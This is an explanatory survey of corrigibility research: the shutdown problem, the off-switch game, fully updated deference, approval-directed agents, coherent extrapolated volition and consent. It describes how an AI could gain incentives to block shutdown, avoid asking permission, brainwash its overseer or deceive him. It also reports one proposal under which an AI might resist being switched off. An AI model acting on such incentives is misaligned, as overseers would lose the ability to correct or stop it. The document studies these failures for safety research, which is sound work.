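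Almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to resist being shut down. An AI that runs a warehouse will ship fewer boxes if someone turns it off, so avoiding shutdown helps it ship boxes, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Soares and colleagues study a simplified version of this, the shutdown problem, in which the AI acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. They look for a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes, where the AI tries to get the highest score) that makes the AI shut down when someone presses the button, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and ensures that it builds only successors that obey the button. The AI should otherwise do its normal work.

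An obvious way to design an AI with a shutdown button is to score it on normal work if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work scores 10 points, the AI expects a press with probability one half, and it can give up 1 point to guarantee either outcome. If shutting down scores 6, the AI blocks the button, because blocking it is worth 9 points and leaving it alone is worth 8 on average. If shutting down scores 14, the AI makes sure the button is pressed, because that is worth 13 points and leaving it alone is worth 12 on average.

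Designers could instead compensate the AI after a press for the score it would otherwise have earned. The AI then has no reason to give up any of its score just to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues show that it also won't give up any of its score to make sure the machines it builds stop on command. It can also exploit the compensation. In their example, an AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for a press is 10, and the AI's expected score rises to 10.

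*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes some of these requirements. It replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind and allows the right response to depend on the circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing one's own shutdown, since an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

Refusing an AI permission is like shutting it down for only one action. An AI with a reason to block its shutdown button therefore has a similar reason to avoid asking, or to word its request so that the person says yes.

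### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, suggested a way to give an AI a reason of its own to wait. Their AI tries to maximise what a particular human values, but it isn't sure what that is. Let U be the value to her of some action the AI could take, with U below zero if the action would harm her. The AI has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the AI thinks possible.
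- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. If the human knows U, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise, so the result is U or 0, whichever is greater. On average this is worth E[max(U, 0)].

The value of max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average, which is the value of waiting, can't be lower than the value of acting or the value of stopping. Waiting is strictly better than both if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human lets the AI go ahead if the action is good for her and stops it if the action is bad, and the AI wants to avoid bad actions anyway.

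The argument needs her decision to depend on U. Suppose she approves at random with probability p. Waiting is then worth pE[U], which never beats the better of acting and stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also discuss people whose decisions are only partly random. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting is

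σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, so π′(U) measures how strongly her decision responds to small changes in value. A correction is any case where she overrides the AI's best guess. The AI gains more from waiting if it is more uncertain or if she judges better, and less if it already has a strong expectation either way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics.

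### The three standards applied to one purchase

Suppose the travel assistant estimates a 90 percent chance that the traveller wants the seat. Buying it is worth +10 if the traveller wants it and −50 if not, in arbitrary units, and not buying it is worth 0. For now, assume that asking itself has no downside and that the seat will still be available when the traveller answers.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
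|---|---|
| Buys without asking or any later review | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 |
| Prior approval, from a perfect reviewer | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Prior approval, from a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad purchases | 9 − 0.864 × 5 = 4.68 |
| Later ratification, where a perfect reviewer can reverse a share r of the harm | 9 − 5(1 − r) = 4 + 5r |
| Hypothetical consent, using a predictor that catches 89% of bad purchases and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones | 0.996 × 9 − 0.11 × 5 ≈ 8.4 |

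The 13.6 and 89 percent rates come from research on people who approve AI agents' actions one by one, and the 0.4 percent rate comes from a developer's deployed permission classifier. Because the settings differ, these rates only illustrate the arithmetic and can't show which standard is best.

A perfect reviewer eliminates the expected loss of 5, but the inattentive one reduces it by only 0.68, even if she never refuses a good purchase. If she refused 8 percent of good purchases, she would lose 0.72 by doing so, more than the 0.68 her review gains, and the assistant would do better not to ask her.

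The row for later ratification also assumes a perfect reviewer, which may make that standard look better than it is. If the same person catches a share q of bad purchases whenever she reviews them, asking first is worth 4 + 5q and asking afterwards is worth 4 + 5qr, which is never more. Reviewing afterwards does better only if it catches enough extra mistakes to make up for the harm that can't be reversed. When half the harm is reversible, it has to catch more than twice as many bad purchases as the earlier review. This is possible, since people may notice an unwanted $900 charge more easily on a card statement than in a queue of thirty requests. With a fully refundable ticket, r is 1, and a perfect later review is worth 9, the same as perfect prior approval.

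The predictor does nearly as well as a perfect reviewer and takes none of the traveller's time. But these calculations count only outcomes, so Sun's surgeon, who reshaped a patient's nose against his wishes and correctly predicted that he would love it, would score very well. If a refusal should bind the assistant even when overriding it would leave the traveller happy, as Enoch's idea of sovereignty suggests, a designer has to add a separate rule or penalty for that.

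### What asking costs

Suppose that each question reduces the payoff by c. Asking the perfect reviewer is then worth 9 − c, which is better than buying without asking if c is below 5. With the inattentive reviewer, asking is better only if c is below 0.68. If the assistant can use the predictor instead, even a perfect reviewer is worth asking only if c is below about 0.59.

The break-even point also depends on the probability p that the purchase is bad. An assistant that would otherwise buy the seat gains 50p by asking a perfect reviewer, and one that would otherwise not buy it gains 10(1 − p). If a question costs 1, the assistant should ask when p is between 2 and 90 percent, buy when p is lower, and not buy when p is higher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a general version of this rule, in which a system defers when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected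 loss plus the cost of the query. The survey adds that deferring is most valuable before the system has committed itself, because side effects build up as it continues.

If the predictor runs first, then with the numbers above, the assistant gains more by asking about a purchase that passes than about one that is flagged. About 96 percent of flagged purchases are bad, so asking about one instead of dropping it gains only 0.39 on average. Only about 1.2 percent of the purchases that pass are bad, but a bad purchase does so much harm that asking about one that passes, instead of simply making it, gains 0.61 on average. A predictor that blocked more good purchases would reverse this.

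Delay also reduces the value of asking. In the original flight case, the user was out of reach for five hours and the seat would probably sell. If the seat is still available with probability s when the answer arrives, asking a perfect reviewer is worth 9s. By this measure, the assistant should buy immediately if s is below 4/9, or about 44 percent. Competition can make the problem worse. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether corrigibility survives when several AI agents interact. If two travellers' assistants want the last seat and each expects the other to buy it without asking, waiting probably means losing the seat. Both may then act without permission, although either would have waited without the competitor.

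A person who uses several AI agents also has to divide her attention among them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation with separate costs for interrupting her, for the time she spends answering, and for delay. Each agent is missing some detail. It can ask her, search old records, or carry on with work that doesn't need the detail. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. For example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the records contain the detail, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 percent chance.

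An agent with nothing else to do should choose between searching and asking based on how many searches have failed. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, since it can work while it waits for the answer. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that scores each agent's situation separately is optimal, because one agent's question can delay another's. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost averaged within 0.07 percent of the best possible and was 18 to 31 percent lower than under three standard rules for when to ask.

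This model treats a detail found in the records the same as an answer from the person. That's reasonable for a missing fact such as a delivery address, but not for permission, because an assistant can't get permission just by learning what a person likes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore keeps the AI's beliefs about the user separate from a ledger that changes only when an answer includes a verified permission.

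Wang and colleagues also assume that every answer is correct. But because of approval fatigue, an extra question can make the answers to all the others less reliable. An AI that asks about everything could reduce a reviewer's value from 5 to 0.68. Asking too rarely is also a common mistake. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging proposed actions.

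### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI waits because it is uncertain, but it may become more certain as it learns. Suppose the assistant studies so many of the traveller's bookings that the chance of a bad purchase falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. The gain from asking a perfect reviewer then falls from 5 to 0.05. If she mistakenly refuses one good purchase in a hundred, those refusals lose about 0.1, which is more than asking gains, so the assistant should stop asking. An AI that has learned everything it can from people no longer has a reason to defer to them, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call the problem of fully updated deference.

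If the AI has learned the right things, this may not matter much, at least to someone who cares only about outcomes. The danger is that it finishes learning and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would accept advice about the colour, but objections to the paperclips would not change its plans. Soares and colleagues made a similar point in 2015. An AI built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

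The AI may also have other ways to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's decision is the only source of this information. If there were others, the AI might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it, deference then depends on the "information architecture" as well as on how well calibrated the AI is. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme case in which a sufficiently advanced AI takes its programmers apart to learn everything about them. Even an AI that simply expects to know enough in a month has a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

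One reply is to keep the AI uncertain on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this and found that the AI in their model creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and becomes ineffective when it is too unsure of what people want.

A better reply is that an AI which starts with a wide enough range of hypotheses, and updates on them correctly, will stop deferring only when it has good reason to. The paperclip AI went wrong because its designers never gave it the hypothesis that people don't want paperclips. The dispute is then about whether anyone can write down a range of hypotheses that includes what people really want. Even if the range includes the right hypothesis, watching people may not be enough to identify it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant can hit an "inference ceiling" when the same behaviour would be best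 under two different goals. For example, if the cheapest flight is always also the earliest, a traveller's bookings can't show which feature she cares about. The paper's remedy relies on people choosing actions that reveal their goals, and on the assistant interpreting those actions as chosen for that purpose.

### When the AI has the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove an AI's incentive to obey. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game, an AI tries to help a person while learning what she values. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the AI calculates the risky action's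 value as 2 or +54.

A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because either value is greater than 1. The human loses 50 in 5 percent of games, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can never win more than 2, no strategy gives her a positive average. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. The faulty AI is still uncertain, as the off-switch game requires, but both answers it considers possible are wrong, and both make shutting down look bad.

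Carey then hard-codes the AI to obey the shutdown instruction instead of letting it decide. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut down an AI that ignores her, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can avoid situations where the button works, it does, and the average becomes negative again. Compensating the AI for shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it even slightly better off.

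A defender of the off-switch game could call this objection unfair, because any system can fail if its programmers make mistakes. Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for cases in which something else has gone wrong, so he would prefer it to depend on one small module that people can verify rather than on everything the AI believes about human values. The same reasoning applies to permission, since a payment system that rejects any charge over $800 works even if the assistant has badly misjudged what the traveller wants.

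### When the AI knows more than the person

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth. In practice, a person may know less about that than the AI, which may have read all the code or checked every fare. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which always waiting is a mistake even though the human is perfectly rational.

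A user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job, written for one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Code written for version 1.0 is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code written for version 2.0 is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, which it crashes.

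If the AI always waits, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. Overall, this policy is worth 1. They do better with a policy worth 1.75, in which the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. She answers requests as before, so the whole gain comes from running old code on version 1.0, where she would have refused it.

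They would do even better if the AI told her which code it had, because she could then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. Partial improvements are less predictable, and the best policy can involve less waiting when the human has more information, when the AI has less, or when the two can exchange short messages.

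*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes how a request for permission can itself carry information. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect a broken bracket. Going ahead would be worth −840 on average. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of danger and a 70 percent chance that the job is safe and worth +430, so she expects going ahead to be worth +49. If she doesn't treat the robot's request as evidence, she will approve it. The robot can predict this, so it doesn't ask, and the load will probably fall.

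If both of them understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she will stop it as soon as it asks. Asking is then worthwhile if the probability that she is someone who would want to stop the job exceeds

cost of asking ÷ (harm avoided − cost of her review).

In the example, asking costs 100 and her review costs nothing, so the threshold is 100/840, or about 12 percent. This probability reflects the robot's uncertainty about her priorities, since some operators might care more about speed. The result is a reason for an AI to ask rarely even if asking costs little, because the operator learns nothing from a request that comes before every action. A request that states the danger, such as "The bracket is broken," would also help the operator more than a bare "Proceed?"

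### Making deference a goal in itself

All these models have the AI wait only when waiting serves another goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes waiting a goal in itself. This proposal differs from approval-directed agents, which choose whatever an overseer would rate most highly. Nayebi first proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every problem of a certain class. In those problems, the AI can shut itself down or rewrite its own reward, and some outcomes that people consider catastrophic score slightly above zero.

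Nayebi's design uses five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The AI gets +1 on the first score for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. The weight on this score must exceed the sum of the weight on truthfulness, half the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and the most that the task could contribute. Nayebi proves that under these conditions the AI always waits when it can, however confident it is and however irrational the human is. This removes the problem of fully updated deference, because the AI no longer waits in order to learn.

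The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the scores. Carey's sign error in the deference score would make the AI prefer not to wait, but Nayebi shows that small errors in the learned scores or in the AI's planning lead to only a small probability of failure. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has modified it, although auditors can check its behaviour over a limited period.

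An AI that always waits ignores the burden of asking. In the flight example, it would ask even if that burden were 6 and asking could save only 5. Overman and Bayati (2025) try to account for this burden in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, their AI either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or gets ready to intervene, and she can override it only if it asks. They prove that if the AI acts more independently because doing so benefits it, the human is no worse off. The proof assumes that the AI's and the human's incentives line up in a particular way and that asking is a burden on the AI. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as requirements for designers to meet when they set the burdens and penalties. In a simple simulated world with pools of lava, the AI learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere. The simulated human knew nothing about the task and picked random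 moves that avoided the lava, which was enough to prevent every accident.

Nayebi's guarantee that the AI will wait holds for any human, but his proof that the AI benefits her requires her to be vigilant, meaning that she stops the AI whenever her information suggests that stopping is better. He proves that an AI can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm on average. For example, if the chance of a bad purchase rises from 10 to 30 percent, buying the seat is worth 7 − 15, or −8. An assistant that always asks permission will still lose 8 on average if the traveller always taps "yes".

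## Proposals to build AI systems around human approval or consent

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building AI systems around the answers people would give after careful thought, which might guide an AI better than the answers of a user who taps "yes" to every request. His essay, which now appears as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a hypothetical AI called Arthur and its overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

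### Approval of acts

In Christiano's proposal, an AI called Arthur relies on hypothetical approval. It makes thousands of decisions by predicting how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each action, without Hugh rating any of them. Enoch says any appeal to hypothetical approval must specify the conditions under which it would be given, and Christiano specifies that Hugh understands the situation and has plenty of time. But Hugh would not always have agreed to the highest-rated action. If he would dislike every option, Arthur takes the one he would dislike least, so it matters a good deal whether the options include doing nothing and asking Hugh.

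The imagined Hugh rates actions, not outcomes. In chess, Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best after long study, whereas an AI with the goal of winning plays the move most likely to win, even if Hugh would call it a blunder. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* draws an analogy with the chess program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests at first glance. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it picks after searching through many continuations. Christiano wants AI to act on the human equivalent of this last preference.

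This makes Arthur a weaker player, because it only plays moves that look good to both Arthur and Hugh. Christiano thinks it also makes mistakes less dangerous. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from its makers. But if Hugh is apathetic and would rate actions superficially, Arthur does a half-hearted job, and somebody notices. In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano adds that even a very crude model of people predicts that they won't approve of being killed.

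Arthur likewise shuts down when told to because Hugh would rate obeying highly. It does so however confident it is about everything else, unlike the AI in the off-switch game, which defers out of uncertainty. But if Hugh would, on reflection, approve of ignoring the order, Arthur ignores it.

### Where the ratings come from

Designers have to tell a computer what "Hugh's approval" means, and one way is to describe it. If the AI can answer questions in ordinary language, designers can ask it what rating between 0 and 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh then never has to enter a rating, and designers can replace him with a wiser overseer by changing a few words in the question.

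Arthur could instead learn from examples. After Arthur acts, Hugh may enter a rating for that action, or for any other action Arthur could have taken. Arthur chooses whatever it expects Hugh to rate most highly, if he rates anything at all. This version forecasts real approval after the fact, so it is closer to later ratification. Christiano came to expect that practical systems would look most like this one. (Researchers have since run experiments that use approval as a reward in training.)

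Christiano thinks Arthur, an AI that learns from Hugh's ratings, has less reason to tamper with them than an ordinary reward-maximiser would, because Hugh also rates the actions Arthur didn't take. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or brainwash Hugh. Hugh as he is would rate doing nothing 0.9 and brainwashing 0, while a brainwashed Hugh would rate them 0 and 1.

A system that maximises the rating it will receive from Hugh would brainwash him, because brainwashing earns a rating of 1 and doing nothing earns 0.9. Arthur instead starts from its estimate, p, of the probability that it will end up brainwashing Hugh. It then expects a rating of 0.9(1 − p) for doing nothing and p for brainwashing, so it leaves him alone if p is below about 47 percent. If p is higher, Arthur brainwashes him, which makes its prediction come true. Christiano called the method promising but wouldn't use it where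 the stakes were high.

In his most ambitious version, Arthur takes each step of reasoning only because Hugh would approve of that step. Otherwise, Arthur might pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh well, and it might discover harmful actions that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstands them. With this restriction, Arthur won't look for such actions, because Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes.

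A program can't decide every operation by working out whether Hugh would approve of it, because working that out requires operations of its own, such as moving numbers around in memory. At some level it has to run without checking, and its programmers have to choose simple procedures that they expect to produce approved results. One sceptic objected that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent without internal goals.

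### The bridge

How Hugh uses the rating scale matters too. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose the alternative is a slow detour, and Hugh gives the better action a 1 and the other a 0.

| How Hugh rates | Action | If the bridge is safe (99%) | If it is not (1%) | Expected rating |
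|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All or nothing | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By how much is at stake | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By how much is at stake | Detour | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9901 |

With all-or-nothing ratings, Arthur drives across, because crossing is very probably the better action and a fatal crash gets the same rating as a wasted half hour. Christiano suggests, among other remedies, that Hugh rate a wrong crossing very badly and needless caution only slightly below the best. With those ratings, shown in the lower half of the table, Arthur takes the detour.

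The margin is tiny, though. If Hugh rated a needless detour 0.98, the detour's expected rating would fall to 0.9802, and Arthur would cross. With a 1 percent risk of collapse, Arthur takes the detour only if Hugh rates a collapse as more than 99 times as bad as a needless detour. Most people would consider a deadly collapse far worse than that, but they couldn't express this by scoring actions out of ten.

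Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew, rating crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He recommends using both remedies. Judging by what Arthur knew seems closer to what people want from prior approval. Ratings that use hindsight reflect luck as well as the quality of the decision, as with the traveller whose interview is cancelled during the flight.

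### Long reflection, the wrong overseer and persuasive actions

Christiano worries that after very long reflection Hugh might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

A description of the overseer could also pick out the wrong person. That person would have a reason to approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, since Hugh would otherwise notice the mistake and fix it. Arthur would then deceive Hugh while faithfully following the wrong overseer. Christiano thinks a botched description is more likely to fail harmlessly than to pick out someone who would scheme against Hugh. He is more concerned about learning from examples, where an outsider who could enter ratings later might influence Arthur as soon as Arthur expected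 those ratings.

He also suggests using actual prior approval as a safeguard. When the stakes are high, the imagined Hugh should sometimes give his top rating to "consult the real Hugh", even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

Critics have a more basic objection to searching for the action with the highest approval. Suppose a computer runs a perfect simulation of Hugh, shows him a description of every possible action and has him rate each one. With enough descriptions, one will get a top rating because reading it persuades or unhinges him. Defenders reply that designers can limit Arthur to actions too small to contain a whole scheme. They also want Hugh, helped by AI assistants, to be smarter than whatever proposes the actions. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts on this point, including the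 worry that picking the action with the top approval score is still maximisation and brings the same problems.

Yudkowsky (an AI theorist at MIRI) raised a related objection, which Christiano reports on Arbital. Arthur might learn the rule that Hugh approves of whatever maximises expected utility, define "utility" slightly wrongly, and kill him because the faulty definition recommends it. Christiano answers that this would be a comically bad prediction of what Hugh would approve of, and that the real issue is how hard it is for an AI to recognise this. Ryan Carey partly agrees, arguing that a slightly wrong model of approval may still lead to decent behaviour if the AI picks from the sorts of things people ordinarily do. Carey adds that an AI that searches every possibility for the highest score is more likely to find the rare case where the model is badly wrong.

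Steven Byrnes (2026) gives the most recent defence of approval-directed agents in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. He rejects IDA, Christiano's scheme for training such agents, but wants to save the idea behind it. He builds on a comparison by Abram Demski. An AI that seeks a good evaluation from a human has a reason to brainwash him. But if the human as he is now evaluates the AI's plans, a plan to brainwash him scores badly, and the AI drops it.

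Byrnes thinks human pride already depends on whether we imagine someone we admire approving of a plan now. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love his praise. Tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest would earn his real approval later, but Alex won't do it because Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan.

Byrnes takes two problems from Demski and doesn't claim to solve them. First, no human can inspect the billions or trillions of plans an AI considers, so the AI needs a learned stand-in, which can judge plans differently from the person it replaces. Second, an evaluator can't judge a plan that he doesn't understand, such as one for inventing futuristic nanotechnology. One commenter adds that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it.

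### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) departed much further from what people say they want than Christiano's essay did ten years later. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his "volition", because Fred would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

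Christiano has used a similar example to show that his own proposal requires much less of the overseer, Hugh. If the AI's evidence suggests that the diamond is in box A, Hugh should approve of taking A, even if the diamond turns out to be in B. He needs to know only what the AI knows to rate that act, but he might need to know more than humanity has yet learned before he could say which whole future he would prefer.

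Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal for an AI that works out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI acts where those wishes agree. Strong wishes count for more, so a firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent.

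Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolated wish lies from the real person, whom he calls Fred. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the wish if someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people who help each other should stop at the short distance, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky lets the AI look further because he thinks different precautions apply to it.

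One of those precautions is to be conservative about a "yes" from people's distant selves and to listen carefully for a "no". Suppose much wiser versions of us would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

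In Enoch's terms, CEV might serve nonalienation but leaves little room for sovereignty, because nobody has to ask the people concerned. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* considers adding one actual decision. It describes CEV as too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI and asks whether the builders should inspect the result before running it. If the ancient Greeks had built such a system, they might have overruled it after seeing that the result included no glorious deaths in battle. Without an inspection, though, a programming error could have destroyed them. As a compromise, one person could see the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", passing nothing else to the programmers. That person would then decide, on everyone else's behalf, whether to act on their hypothetical consent.

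The method of combining people's wishes can also go wrong. In Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates bargain over the future, and in his original version a randomly chosen delegate takes over if they fail to agree. Suppose 99 delegates in 100 would create a heaven worth +1 to everyone, while the remaining one sincerely wants a hell worth −100 to the others. Failing to agree then has an expected value of 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, for each of the 99, who would do better to give the fanatic all the resources in exchange for leaving people unharmed. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and Yudkowsky agrees in a 2023 note on Arbital that it rules out random choice as the fallback. Cederborg suggests bringing consent back in by counting a preference about a person, Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it.

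### What the makers "would have wanted"

Oleg Trott's *Alignment* reduces extrapolation to one sentence in a language model's instructions. The model should do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted it to do. Trott specifies the person as she was before superhuman AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating her afterwards.

The drawback is that the AI wouldn't defer to her if she changed her mind. Trott accepts that it might resist being switched off if it concluded that her earlier self would have wanted it to resist. It would treat her order to stop only as further evidence of what her earlier self would have wanted.

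Commenters replied that Trott had reinvented CEV for a single person, and that stating a goal is different from building a machine that pursues it. A model trained only to predict internet text continues an instruction with the text likely to follow it online, which may be fiction about an obedient AI. Others doubt there is any fact about what a person would have wanted after more thought. Her conclusions might depend on her mood when she heard each argument, and there is no standard way to make someone smarter while keeping her the same person.

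One commenter replied that an AI needn't find a single best answer, since people would love any of a great many possible futures. This is reasonable if the aim is a good future, but it doesn't help much with consent. If a person would approve an action after one course of reflection and reject it after another, whether she "would have wanted" it depends on which course the AI imagines.

### A helper that waits for informed consent

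Demski has sketched a helper that starts from consent instead. He imagines a golem that hates every moment of its existence and would prefer to die, but can't admit this to itself and says it loves life. It might realise the truth after enough thought, but not for a long time. An AI that acted on the golem's reflective wishes might kill it now. Demski thinks respecting the golem's autonomy means leaving it alive. The AI may discuss the golem's wishes with it but shouldn't set out to convince it that it wants to die.

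His example of such a helper is a household robot that acts only when it is confident that its owner wants the action and understands the consequences. It needs consent even to watch the owner, and infers that consent from prominent warnings on the packaging. The instruction booklet advises the owner to start by giving the robot permission to discuss commands, because otherwise it may fail to act without explaining why. The robot doesn't ask about private matters, even if the answers would help it more than anything else.

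Demski lets the robot infer consent because he thinks that strictly requiring explicit consent would force the owner to approve every movement of the robot's arm. If the robot knows that she takes cream, it can put cream in her coffee without asking. She seems to have given implied consent to the cream, since her habits show what she means by her order. But the robot works with probabilities, and by the same method it might infer that she would probably enjoy a pastry too, which is a guess about what she would have agreed to.

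It is harder to say which consequences a person has to understand to consent to an action. If she sends the robot out for bananas, its walk will disturb the air and eventually change which cities hurricanes hit. Demski thinks she can consent to the errand without knowing this. But if the robot walked in a way chosen to set off a series of hurricanes and an economic collapse, she would have to consent to that separately. Cities are destroyed in both cases, so the size of the effect can't explain why only the second needs separate consent.

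Demski compares this to the unsolved problem of measuring an AI's impact on the world and offers no definition. One could borrow the material fact standard from agency law and require the owner to understand any consequence that the robot foresees and that might change her answer. The robot would then have to predict what she would say if she knew of the consequence, so even a system built on actual consent would rely partly on hypothetical consent.

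The AI would also have to work out what its owner believes and wants. Demski explains in *Policy Alignment* that it can't do this from her behaviour alone, because any values will fit what she does, given the right assumptions about her irrationality. If she leaves her coffee untouched, she may dislike it or have forgotten it.

Some readers asked why the robot needs a rule about consent, since an AI that learned everything people value would learn that they value autonomy. Demski replied that the rule, like corrigibility, is useful in case the learning goes wrong. A critic argued that corrigibility has an advantage over the rule because a somewhat corrigible AI would tend to become more so, as its overseer would prefer, while an AI that partly respects consent has no similar tendency. Demski also leaves open whose consent the robot needs. It might ask only the people affected by a small errand,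 but an action that changed the whole future would seem to need everyone's agreement.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that everyone with a stake in an AI's role negotiate the standards for it. They argue that an individual's preferences change over time and between contexts, so a general assistant should aim to be a good assistant instead of matching them. A standard for household robots might list the risks a robot must mention before an errand. Such prior approval of rules could spare the robot's owner many questions, but the agreed standard might still permit something she would have refused.

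### Consent from someone much less powerful

Each of these proposals needs some evidence of what a person wants. Ramana Kumar argues in *Consent across power differentials* that a party with enough power over someone can shape any such evidence, even inadvertently. For example, a babysitter may know from experience how the setting affects what a child notices, feels and asks for. If she sets out the paints before asking what the child would like to do, she has largely decided the answer.

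Kumar doesn't think good intentions solve the problem, because a powerful party that loves the other person may still know more, think faster and predict better. Kumar also thinks one round of questions and agreement isn't enough, because the weaker party needs recourse, including room to change their mind and to realise things they couldn't have anticipated. Kumar has no complete answer, but suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. Another possibility is that people's wishes are not solid enough to be what we should respect.

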